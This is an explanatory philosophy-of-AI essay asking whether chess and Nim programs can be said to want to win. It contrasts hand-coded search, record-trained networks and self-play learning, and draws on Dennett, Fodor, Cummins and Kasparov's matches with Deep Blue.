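# When a Game-Playing Program Can Be Said to Want to Win: Hand-Coded and Learned Play

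## How game-playing programs choose their moves

People who play chess against a computer often say that it wants to win, fears for its king, or is after a pawn. A player can often predict the computer's reply by asking what an opponent who wanted to win would do next, a method the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Whether such remarks are true depends on what they claim and on how the program works.

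Saying that a program "wants to win" may mean that it has feelings, so that winning would please it and losing would hurt. It may mean that the program has an inner goal state, something inside the running program that stands for winning and that other parts use to pick a move. Or it may mean only that the program's moves consistently steer the game towards a win whatever the opponent does. This last, behaviourist sense implies nothing about feeling. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a child may badly want to win but play too poorly to show any tendency towards winning, and a machine might win every time with nothing inside it that stands for winning.

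Some programs play by instructions that programmers wrote line by line. Others learned by predicting the moves in stored games, or by playing and having their behaviour adjusted after each win or loss. Some philosophers think this history determines what a program's goal is, if it has one. Others think only its present workings or its predictable behaviour count. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how each kind of program chooses a move.

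### Play that programmers write by hand

The classic design has two parts, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls a search function and an evaluation function. The search function works through possible moves and replies before the program chooses. The evaluation function scores how good a position is for one side. Alan Turing proposed this design in the early 1950s, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it.

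An early evaluation function for chess comes from the engineer Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. It is a weighted sum of the differences between the two sides:

score = w₁(White₁ − Black₁) + w₂(White₂ − Black₂) + …

Each bracket compares White's and Black's amounts of one feature, and w is that feature's weight. A pawn has a weight of 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and the king 200. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of weak pawn) subtracts half a point from its side's score. Mobility, the number of legal moves available, adds a tenth of a point per move. Shannon offered the formula as an illustration and listed other terms a fuller version should include, such as attacks on the squares next to a king. He thought the weights would have to come from experiment.

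An example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose White has one more knight than Black but two fewer pawns, and material is otherwise equal. The material term is then 3 − 2 = +1. White has 30 legal moves and Black has 36, so the mobility term is 0.1 × (30 − 36) = −0.6. A king-safety term subtracts 0.3 (a value assumed for this example) for each attacked square beside a player's own king. If Black attacks three such squares and White attacks none, this term is −0.9. The total is −0.5, slightly in Black's favour, although White is ahead in material. If a spectator says the program fears for its king, the −0.9 is the closest thing in the code to that fear.

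To choose a move, the program scores the positions that each move could lead to. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest score among its three replies. White then plays the move whose lowest score is highest, a rule called minimax. In Shannon's example the lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The calculation assumes that Black will not blunder, even if another move would lead to a much better position for White if Black did. In deeper trees, the program scores the final positions and works backwards in the same way.

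The program can skip much of this work and still choose the same move. Once it has found a move that guarantees +1, and then finds that another allows a reply worth −7, it can drop the second move without scoring the remaining replies. Alpha-beta pruning does this throughout the tree.

A program that could search every game to its end would need no evaluation function. It would need only terminal values, the numbers it gives to finished games, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Chess has far too many variations for this. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, which gives about 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years. A chess program therefore searches only a few moves ahead and uses the evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. Shannon included checkmate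 in his function "artificially" by giving the king a weight of 200, more than the other terms could total.

In most middle-game positions, no line within the program's reach ends in mate, so it chooses its move by comparing the two sides' pawns, mobility and similar features. Winning itself affects the choice only when the end of the game is within range of the search, which matters for what the program can be said to want. Its play can still look purposeful. Shannon pointed out that such a machine would "readily sacrifice a queen" to gain more material later or to give mate, provided the whole combination lay within the depth it could calculate. He added that one could change its style simply by altering coefficients, for instance by putting high values on positional weaknesses to get a positional player.

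Deep Blue used this design on an enormous scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the victory over Kasparov to several factors, including a single-chip chess search engine, massive parallel computing, a strong emphasis on search extensions (following some lines deeper than others) and a complex evaluation function. The machine examined around 200 million positions a second. If Deep Blue had an inner goal state, it would have to be among the scores that the search passed back up the tree, where a feeling has no obvious place. The score for mate would be the obvious candidate.

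Even programs of this family are hand-coded to varying degrees. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free chess program that won that year's computer championship. People devised its features, such as material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, but the weights on those features were tuned partly by hand and partly automatically.

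### Play that a program learns from records

A programmer with no theory of good chess can still use other people's games. The usual tool is a policy network, a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move. Training shows it a position from a stored game and compares its probabilities with the move in the record. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the recorded move becomes a little more probable. The quantity to reduce is the next-move prediction loss:

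loss = −log P(a | s)

Here s is the position, a is the recorded move, and P(a | s) is the probability the network gave that move. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 2.3 if the network gave the recorded move a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave it 0.9. Reducing this loss over millions of positions produces a record-trained program, one whose moves resemble those in the records.

The formula includes the position and the move played, but not who won the game. The loser's moves therefore count as much as the winner's, and a blunder counts as much as a brilliant sacrifice. Training the network only on strong players' games gives it stronger moves to imitate, but the training loss is still lowest when it imitates them most closely, whether or not they were good.

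An aim at winning may still enter through the training data. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used this loss to train one of their networks on positions from games on the chess site Lichess. The network learned to predict the move Stockfish 16 picked as best in each position, rather than the move the human player had made. This loss does not include the game's result either, but Stockfish searched for winning chances to choose every move that the network learned to copy.

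In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) further trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on 2.8 million chess games written out as text. Each game record began with the result, and the model learned to predict each piece of text from the text before it. A model trained this way can learn how the moves that follow "1-0", a win for White, differ from those that follow "0-1", a win for Black. The result serves as context for the prediction, like the name of an opening. The training never rewards the model for winning, and it takes experiments to find out whether such a program plays to win or merely imitates the games it was trained on.

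### Play that a program learns from results

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He imagined a higher-level program that would change the evaluation function based on the results of past games, but the methods he knew of did not seem very practical to him.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, made the idea work on a large scale. It began with random weights and knew nothing about chess except the rules. Its network takes a position s and returns two things: a list p of move probabilities, and a single number v, which forecasts the final result. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many simulated lines from the present position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has so far tried little. The search ends with its own set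 of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. When the game is over the program scores the final position as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is small when the forecast was close to the result. If the network forecast 0.2 for a side, this term is 0.64 if that side won and 1.44 if it lost. The term with π and p is the move-prediction loss again, except that the moves to predict now come from the program's own search. The last term only discourages very large weights.

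A win therefore changes the probability of the winner's moves only indirectly, by correcting the forecast v. Better forecasts direct later searches towards positions from which the program has tended to win, and training adjusts the move probabilities to match those searches. Like a record-trained network, AlphaZero's network learns by imitation, but it imitates searches that wins and losses have shaped, and in that sense AlphaZero is an outcome-trained program. It overtook the 2016 Stockfish after four hours of training, and once fully trained it played 100 games against that program without losing.

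AlphaZero's programmers defined a win by hand and gave it the value +1. Had they swapped the signs for wins and losses, the same training would presumably have produced a program that was good at getting itself checkmated. Anyone who thinks that learned goals are more truly a program's own than coded goals has to account for this hand-coded value.

### Learning and searching are separate choices

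Game-playing programs differ in two independent ways. A program's evaluation or its move choices may come from a programmer or from training. The program may also search through moves and replies or pick a move without searching, and all combinations of these exist.

Modern Stockfish searches with a learned evaluation. Its developers removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and the release notes describe the resulting evaluation as "fully neural network-based". Stockfish still searches, and on the best hardware version 18 covers over 500 million positions a second, according to its release announcement.

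Ruoss and colleagues report that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish developers rescored all of their hundreds of billions of training positions with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's method and learns by self-play. Game results have therefore shaped the newest Stockfish indirectly, through Leela's judgements, while people wrote the search that uses those judgements. This mixed origin complicates any theory on which the origin of a behaviour fixes its goal.

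Learned programs can also play well without search. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the best, without trying out replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven.) The absence of a search procedure in the code does not settle whether something like look-ahead happens inside such a network.

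The same researchers measured how much search adds to a network's playing strength. In their tournament, Leela's policy network had a rating of 2292 when it immediately played its most probable move, and 2858 when it searched 400 simulated lines per move. AlphaZero's policy network was rated 1777 alone and 2470 with search. A policy network from an outcome-trained program can therefore play a respectable game without search, but it plays much better with it.

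Hand-coded play without search is the oldest combination. Shannon mentions a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which played king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules and forced mate however its human opponent defended. It therefore tended steadily towards checkmate without learning or looking ahead.

### Three programs for a game of stones

Chess is too large for anyone to work out the effects of these differences on paper, so a much smaller game is helpful. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player can win by always leaving the opponent a multiple of four. If the opponent then takes k stones, the player takes 4 − k, which reduces the pile to the next multiple of four and eventually to zero.

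Program A uses this method as a hand-coded rule. It divides the number of stones in the pile by four and takes the remainder. If the remainder is zero, it takes one stone, because it has to take at least one.

Program B has the rules of the game and a search procedure. It follows every line of play to the last stone, scores the line +1 if it took that stone and −1 if the opponent did, and works backwards by minimax to choose a move. If all its moves score the same, it takes one stone.

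Program C is a policy network trained to predict the next move in records of expert games with piles of up to 20 stones. The experts left a multiple of four stones whenever they could and otherwise took one stone. We assume that C fits these records perfectly and always plays its most probable move.

With six stones on the table, A computes a remainder of two and takes two. B takes two because it finds that this leaves four, after which it can get the last stone against any reply, while taking one or three lets the opponent force a win. C takes two because the experts did. The three programs make the same move on every pile in the records, and all consistently tend to get the last stone. Only B contains a number assigned to winning. Nothing in A represents the last stone, though the person who wrote its rule certainly had it in mind.

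Program A is close to a toy that people could buy in the 1960s. Rosenberg (2024), in *Computation*, a set of university lecture notes, describes Dr. Nim, a sloping plastic board on which a human player and the toy take turns to release one to three marbles. The standard game starts with 15 marbles, and whoever takes the last one loses. Three plastic wings flip as marbles pass and return to the same arrangement after every fourth marble. The toy's whole strategy is to end its turn when the wings reach one particular arrangement. Yet Rosenberg describes the toy as "biding its time for a player misstep" when it takes a single marble in a lost position. According to a holidaymaker's account published by Evil Mad Scientist, a maker of electronics kits, the question of whether Dr. Nim can think also appeared in the toy's manual. People readily use mental language for a cycle of four plastic positions,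 so how naturally such language comes is weak evidence that it is true.

If the rules of the stone game change so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the piles to leave the opponent become 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Suppose someone changes only the terminal values in program B, so that taking the last stone scores −1 and leaving it to the opponent scores +1. Programs A and C stay as they were. The table shows how many stones each program takes.

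| Stones in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C when the last stone wins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B when the last stone loses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and C when the last stone loses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

B plays the new game perfectly. It loses only from piles of 1, 5, 9 and so on, and only to an opponent who makes no mistake. A still leaves multiples of four, which now give the opponent a winning position, and when two or three stones are left, it takes them all and loses. Against an opponent who knows the new game, A loses from every pile. C does the same on all the piles in its records.

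The comparison makes A look slightly worse than it is. B did not detect the rule change either, and with its old terminal values it would have kept taking the last stone and losing. A can also be fixed by changing one line, so that it subtracts one from the pile before dividing by four. But a programmer has to solve the new game before making that fix, while changing B requires knowing only which player wins. Dr. Nim's makers had solved the game in advance. Rougetet, in *Machines Designed to Play Nim Games*, notes that players could set the toy for either version, so that the last marble won or lost. C has no line of code that would be useful to edit. Someone has to collect expert games of the new version and retrain it, and until then it keeps making the moves that used to win.

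## The view that useful prediction justifies saying a program wants to win

Someone playing against a chess program has to guess its next move. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to go about it.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing electrical signals through its circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a computer without power will not reply.

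From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and predicts the program's moves from its instructions. A player who knew the program's evaluation function and how far it searched could in principle work out its reply with pencil and paper. The prediction will be right as long as the machine works as designed.

A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer asks what move would be most rational for it, given certain goals, constraints and information, and expects that move. The goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information may go beyond the position on the board. For example, Dennett's prediction might depend on whether he thinks the computer has information that he can't see four moves ahead.

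Dennett's argument for the intentional stance is practical. He wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent who cannot trace the code can still predict a good program's play by looking for good moves, since the program will tend to make them. If a player attacks the program's queen with a pawn, the player can expect the queen to move or to capture something worth having.

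This method assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move. Either assumption may be false. The player may also misjudge the program's goals, or be too weak to find the move the program will find. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and credited the skill of programmers for making the predictions accurate often enough to be useful.

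Dennett thought it a small step to call the computer's information beliefs and its goals desires. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A player who would rather speak of "belief-analogues" will do the same calculation and expect the same move. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can switch between them, taking the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett remarked that a player can also refuse the intentional stance altogether and accept losing to the computer.

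### Patterns in the moves

The 1971 paper left it unclear whether a useful attribution describes anything real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used an idea from data compression to argue that it does. He printed frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and added random errors. Transmitting such a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer if there are few exceptions. In Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

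Dennett mentions in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. Specifying one of 30 legal moves takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the assumption that the opponent is trying to win narrows these to three, specifying one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over 40 moves, the total falls from about 196 bits to about 63, provided that the move played is always one of the three. The receiver also has to know enough chess to work out which three they are, but can use that knowledge for any number of games.

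Dennett gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update at once according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, so it can run a chess program. An observer could predict what it will do by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict the pattern of cells that represents it. This prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly, but it takes far less work.

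Dennett called his position "mild realism" and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Engineers get correct answers by using the idea of a centre of gravity, although nobody can find one by cutting an object open. A program's desire to win would be real in the same way.

### Coded and learned play on the same footing

If successful prediction is enough to say that a program wants to win, it does not matter where the program's behaviour came from. Dennett drew this conclusion himself, writing that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of, where they came from or whether they are conscious. In 1991 he added that even someone with good evidence about which process produced a pattern can reasonably ignore the process and use the simplest description. He illustrated this with two sets of black bars that looked much alike. A program had made one set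 by printing sharp bars and adding errors, and the other by starting with blurred clusters of dots and gradually sharpening them.

In the game of stones, the hand-coded A, the searching B and the record-trained C make the same moves, so an observer can predict all three equally well by assuming that they are trying to take the last stone. On Dennett's view, either all three want the last stone or none does. If the rules change so that taking the last stone loses, an observer can still predict A and C by assuming that they are trying to take it, but no longer by assuming that they are trying to win.

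How a program was made can still be evidence about what it will do. Dennett expected the intentional stance to work wherever there is reason to think a design is good, and he imagined applying it to creatures on a distant planet because natural selection would have shaped them. Training on wins and losses similarly gives us reason to expect winning moves. If a program was trained on the games of weak players, we have reason to expect weak moves, and an opponent may predict them better by asking what a weak player would do. But if a program trained on game records turned out to be as predictable from the goal of winning as one trained on outcomes, Dennett would have no grounds for treating them differently.

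### Wanting as steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the dangers of advanced AI, take a related view. In *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online supplement, they use "wants" in a behaviourist sense, to mean that an AI behaves as though it wants something. Such an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

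*The Road to Wanting* gives examples to show that such behaviour comes in degrees. A rock that rolls downhill does not qualify, though an object that reached the bottom by repeatedly changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would begin to. A thermostat qualifies a little, since it keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in a wide range of conditions. It can do this without representing the temperature as a number, using a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and trips a switch. But it cannot predict the results of its actions or learn from them, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, Dennett was also willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat.

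Yudkowsky and Soares's next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Unlike the first wasp, which appears to follow a script, this one appears to be trying to get the cricket into the burrow. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows what happened in either wasp's brain, and that the second may only have had a slightly less rigid script.

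They also compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plan new routes. Program C has something like the list of turns. Program B is more like the driver with the map, although someone has to tell it the new destination when the rules change.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* uses chess as its main example of wanting without feeling. It says we can be sure that Deep Blue had not "the slightest passion for chess", because it was an older program whose code people understood in full. Suddenly losing all enjoyment and ambition would cripple a rising human player, but Deep Blue needed neither because its way of finding moves had no place for them. It could still behave as though it "wants to win". In *Higher Games* (2007), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Dennett likewise observed that computers cannot be bored, embarrassed or anxious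 about losing other players' respect, and that nobody can therefore beat them by intimidation.

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition depends on what the thing does when something gets in its way, which an experimenter can test by adding obstacles, whereas Dennett's depends on whether the attribution helps someone predict.

### Kasparov's matches with Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov had strong reasons to predict Deep Blue well, and he described his attempt in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996). In the first game of their 1996 match, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Kasparov thought this was a very human move, one he might have made himself. He saw no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back, and he believed that a computer could not judge the long-term benefits of giving it up. He lost the game. He later learned that Deep Blue had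 calculated all the way to the recovery of the pawn six moves later, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice.

Over the next five games he won three and drew two. He described his approach as denying the computer "any concrete goal to calculate toward". If it could not find a way to win material, attack the king or satisfy another of its programmed priorities, it drifted without a plan. He once slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, so that the machine could not match the position to one in its database and had to calculate for itself. He thought a human opponent would have seen that the change was meaningless and moved on.

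Kasparov therefore won the match by thinking about how the program worked, which is close to the design stance. But in the first game, his beliefs about how computers work had misled him. If he had asked what a strong player would do, he might have expected the pawn move. Reasoning from a program's design can thus give better or worse predictions than the intentional stance, depending on how accurately one understands the design.

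In a more famous story, from the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue was losing the first game when, near the end, it made a strange rook move that led its team to resign at once. Boyd (2015), in a radio talk, relays the statistician Nate Silver's argument that the move badly shook Kasparov, who took it as "a sign of superior intelligence". In a documentary, Silver said the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quotes this remark and invites readers to judge whether it is justified.

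There is good evidence for the bug. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, describes it in a radio story by Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He says the program was calculating a move that would have prolonged the game, but at the last second played a random one instead. *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu, also blames a bug. A contributor to an online forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes passages saying that the same bug had earlier made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn, and that a team member fixed it the night after the first game. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) also cites Hsu's book, but says the team fixed the bug only after the fourth game.

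The evidence that the move affected Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so missed a chance to draw the second game, but Campbell told Foo, "I don't know if this is true or not". Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on him. He could be mistaken about what influenced him, but soon after the match he wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (1997) that his strategy had "worked perfectly" in the first game and that the second game was the decisive one.

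The second game is better evidence, because Kasparov himself said how he had interpreted the machine's play. He wrote that Deep Blue had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives a more ordinary explanation for the move he found hard to believe. The program first preferred a queen move that won material, but the score for that move dropped as it searched further, because Kasparov would get a lot in return. After about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, it chose a bishop move that kept the gains without the drawbacks. The "sense of danger" was this drop in score. The program's log, which the computer scientist Robert Hyatt posted in the forum discussion, shows the score for the queen move falling from 55 to 32 as the search went one level deeper, while the bishop move scored 37.

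Once again Kasparov had expected a computer to grab material, and he would have predicted its move better by asking which move was best. At the end of the same game he made the opposite mistake and assumed that Deep Blue had calculated correctly. It had blundered, and he could have forced a draw by giving check indefinitely, but he resigned because, he wrote, "I trusted the machine's calculations". According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search. A player who kept that limit in mind would have had a reason to look further. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½, so a draw in that game would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same.

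### How Dennett accounts for failed predictions

Dennett had allowed for such failures in 1971. He wrote that a player starts with a high opinion of a program's rationality and lowers it whenever the play reveals flaws. When a prediction about a person fails, people usually first revise their view of what the person knows or wants. Kasparov can be described as doing the same with Deep Blue in 1996. He stopped treating it as an opponent that wanted to win and saw everything that mattered, and began treating it as one that wanted to win material or attack the king and saw only a limited number of moves ahead. This new description still gives the program goals, though he got it from his knowledge of how chess programs work.

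As flaws accumulate, predictions become harder to make, and eventually the predictor stops assuming rationality and falls back on the design stance. Before that point, people normally tolerate some flaws. They still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. They are more guarded about a duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees, and may put "believes" in quotation marks when they say it believes this thing is its mother.

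Dennett also thought that theorists should move to the design stance whenever they can, even if the intentional stance is working. Explaining a move by saying that the program wanted to win relies on what he called a "loan of intelligence", because it assumes the ability to find good moves, which is what needs explaining. An account of the search and the evaluation function explains that ability.

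In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts occasional failures in exchange for a simple description. Someone who bets on a pattern can allow for some errors and still profit. Predictions from the design stance are better than those from the intentional stance, and predictions from the physical stance are better still, but the extra computation is usually too much to be worthwhile. On this account, a single random rook move is noise in a pattern that otherwise holds.

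Dennett argues that bad attributions can be detected even if a believer dismisses every failed prediction as noise. Defending them takes increasingly absurd stories, and people who bet on them do no better than chance. He points out that people have got rich by selling the patterns of astrology, but nobody has by betting on them. If a program's makers had trained it to get itself checkmated, anyone who bet on the assumption that it wanted to win would soon lose money.

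### Whether usefulness is a fact about the program

A harder objection is that a description's usefulness depends on who is using it. A child playing against Dr. Nim, the plastic toy that plays the marble game, may predict it best by supposing that it wants to win. An engineer who knows about the four positions of its wings doesn't need that idea. The toy is the same in both cases, so "it wants to win" seems to reflect the child's knowledge more than the toy. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection of this kind, and Dennett replied to it in a later essay, "True Believers". An extraterrestrial that could calculate every physical cause and effect in its surroundings would be able to predict each of Deep Blue's moves from the state of the computer's circuits, without thinking about chess.

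According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, an article in a Spanish philosophy journal, Dennett replied that such a being would fail to notice something real. A chess example may show what he meant. A program can display a queen move on a screen, print it on paper or make it with a robot arm, and two machines with quite different circuits can both choose that move. The extraterrestrial would predict each physical event correctly but would not see that they were all the same move, or that each machine made it because it led to mate.

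The definition of a real pattern also answers part of the objection. A description shortens the record of a program's games by the same amount whether or not anyone knows the description. Similarly, under Yudkowsky and Soares' definition, a program's tendency to overcome obstacles does not depend on anyone watching. In the engineer's case, the child's description of Dr. Nim remains accurate, but the engineer has a better one.

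Dennett also answers that the objection would apply to people. According to an introductory text on the website of Poplog, a programming system, a player who thinks "it obviously wants to trap me" need not mean it literally, and whether the computer really contains beliefs and desires makes no difference to the game. The text adds that Dennett insists the same may be true of human beliefs and desires. People ascribe them to each other to predict and explain behavior, without looking inside anyone's head. This answer will not persuade a critic who thinks people know their own wants directly, by feeling them.

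Dennett conceded in *Real Patterns* that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, and even make different predictions from them, yet both do well over time. He thought there might then be no further fact about which description was right, so that the choice would be "up to the observer". In the stone game, one observer might say that program A wants the last stone, and another that it wants to leave multiples of four. If both add that it takes one stone when it cannot get what it wants, they predict the same move from every pile, under the old rules and the new, so successful prediction cannot show which observer is right about what A wants.

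Someone who thinks there must be a right answer will want to look inside the program, and Dennett agreed that the intentional stance is no substitute for doing so. He wrote in 1971 that the success of intentional predictions neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design. Deep Blue's opponents could predict good moves by assuming it had the goal of winning, without learning whether anything in the machine represented a win. Dennett thought they could speak of its goals anyway. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard for people. As Dennett describes his view, people's beliefs are real only if the pattern in their behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain.

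## The view that a goal must be represented inside the program

The designer of a chess program complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack the queen with less valuable pieces and gain time whenever it has to retreat. The remark helped predict the rival program's play, and the designer said one could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But according to Dennett, the program had no explicit representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early." An explicit representation is a state inside the running program that stands for something and that the program's other processes can use.

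Dennett used this story to argue against Fodor in a review of Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, which became a chapter of Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978). Fodor held that to believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to a formula in an inner code. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) explains that he spoke of "belief boxes" and "desire boxes". A chess player who wants to win has a formula meaning "I win" in the desire box, where it drives the choice of moves. The same formula in the belief box would make the player confident of winning. This view does not limit wanting to brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes him as an early proponent of defining mental states by their role in a system, whatever the system is made of.

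Fodor argued that an agent making a deliberate choice considers its options, works out the likely consequences of each, ranks those consequences and acts on the ranking. This requires internal representations of the options and consequences, or as he wrote, "No representations, no computations." A chess search fits this description fairly well, since it lists the legal moves, follows them to later positions and ranks those positions by score. Some game-playing programs are therefore good candidates for having goals even by Fodor's strict standard.

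The queen example was awkward for him because the designer seemed to have correctly described a lasting feature of the program's play, although no formula in the program corresponded to that feature. Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer match between people's beliefs and the machinery in their heads.

Fodor replied by distinguishing the data a computer works on from the rules it follows. A computer cannot look up every rule it follows, because it would need another rule for doing the looking up, so some rules have to be built in. If early queen moves come from built-in rules, the program follows those rules without having a belief or a desire about queens. Fodor accepted that people attribute beliefs and desires in such cases, but he considered these cases derivative. Chandler reports that Fodor drew a comparison with water. People once gave that name to all sorts of liquids, and chemistry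 then showed that H₂O made the typical cases behave as they did. Similarly, in Fodor's view, explanations by belief and desire work because of inner states with content, and they fail where those states are missing. Fodor also pointed out that planets obey Kepler's laws without knowing them, since no state representing the laws helps to move a planet.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, answered that nobody in the dispute doubted that talk about beliefs and desires was useful, but he had not seen an argument from its usefulness to the existence of matching inner states. He was still willing to try Fodor's theory as a bold first guess, noting that geneticists had learned a lot by treating genes as simple units, even though the molecular details later turned out not to match.

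### How a program might bring its queen out early

In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) showed that the designer's remark could be true of programs that work in quite different ways. He agreed with Dennett that people often usefully describe a system as having a belief that it doesn't represent anywhere, but complained that Dennett never asked how such descriptions relate to what the system does represent.

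Suppose a program called CHESS has a rule that makes it construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. These circumstances usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen, so CHESS constructs the goal of deploying the queen. Someone reading the code would find nothing about early queen moves, yet the goal exists in the machine's memory while it plays. Cummins found this case boring, because a represented goal explains the behaviour in the ordinary way. But the case shows that one has to examine the running system as well as the code to find which goals are represented.

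In his next case, the information lies in the order of the program's steps. He gives the example of a fault-finding program that checks an appliance's capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be in order, though the program need not have stored that fact. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first, and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others. The programmer might expect this to delay the queen's deployment. But suppose the program scores moves by a rule that was written for the later stages of the game and rewards aggression. Few opening moves by minor pieces are aggressive enough, so the program keeps turning to the queen too early. By then it has in effect assumed that only a queen move is acceptable, without representing early deployment as a goal.

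The habit of bringing the queen out early might also depend on the opponents. CHESS might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents may frustrate, forcing the queen out to protect the knights. Nothing in the program concerns the queen's early deployment, and if anyone has that goal, Cummins says, "it's the opponent's goal!" He compares the program to directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections. They lead to a definite place, but nobody can work out where it is without following them on the ground or on a map.

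Finally, CHESS might contain the instruction that the designer's remark suggests, which is to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins denies that even then the program thinks it should get its queen out, because CHESS executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

Cummins does think that CHESS represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game has just begun. It has internal states that stand for these things, and it can use them as premises in its reasoning. For Cummins, a belief must be usable in this way and open to assessment against evidence. The queen rule meets neither condition, because CHESS cannot draw conclusions from it, combine it with other information or find out that it is bad advice. The programmer could do all of this and presumably believed that early queen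 moves were good, so the rule is evidence of what the programmer believed.

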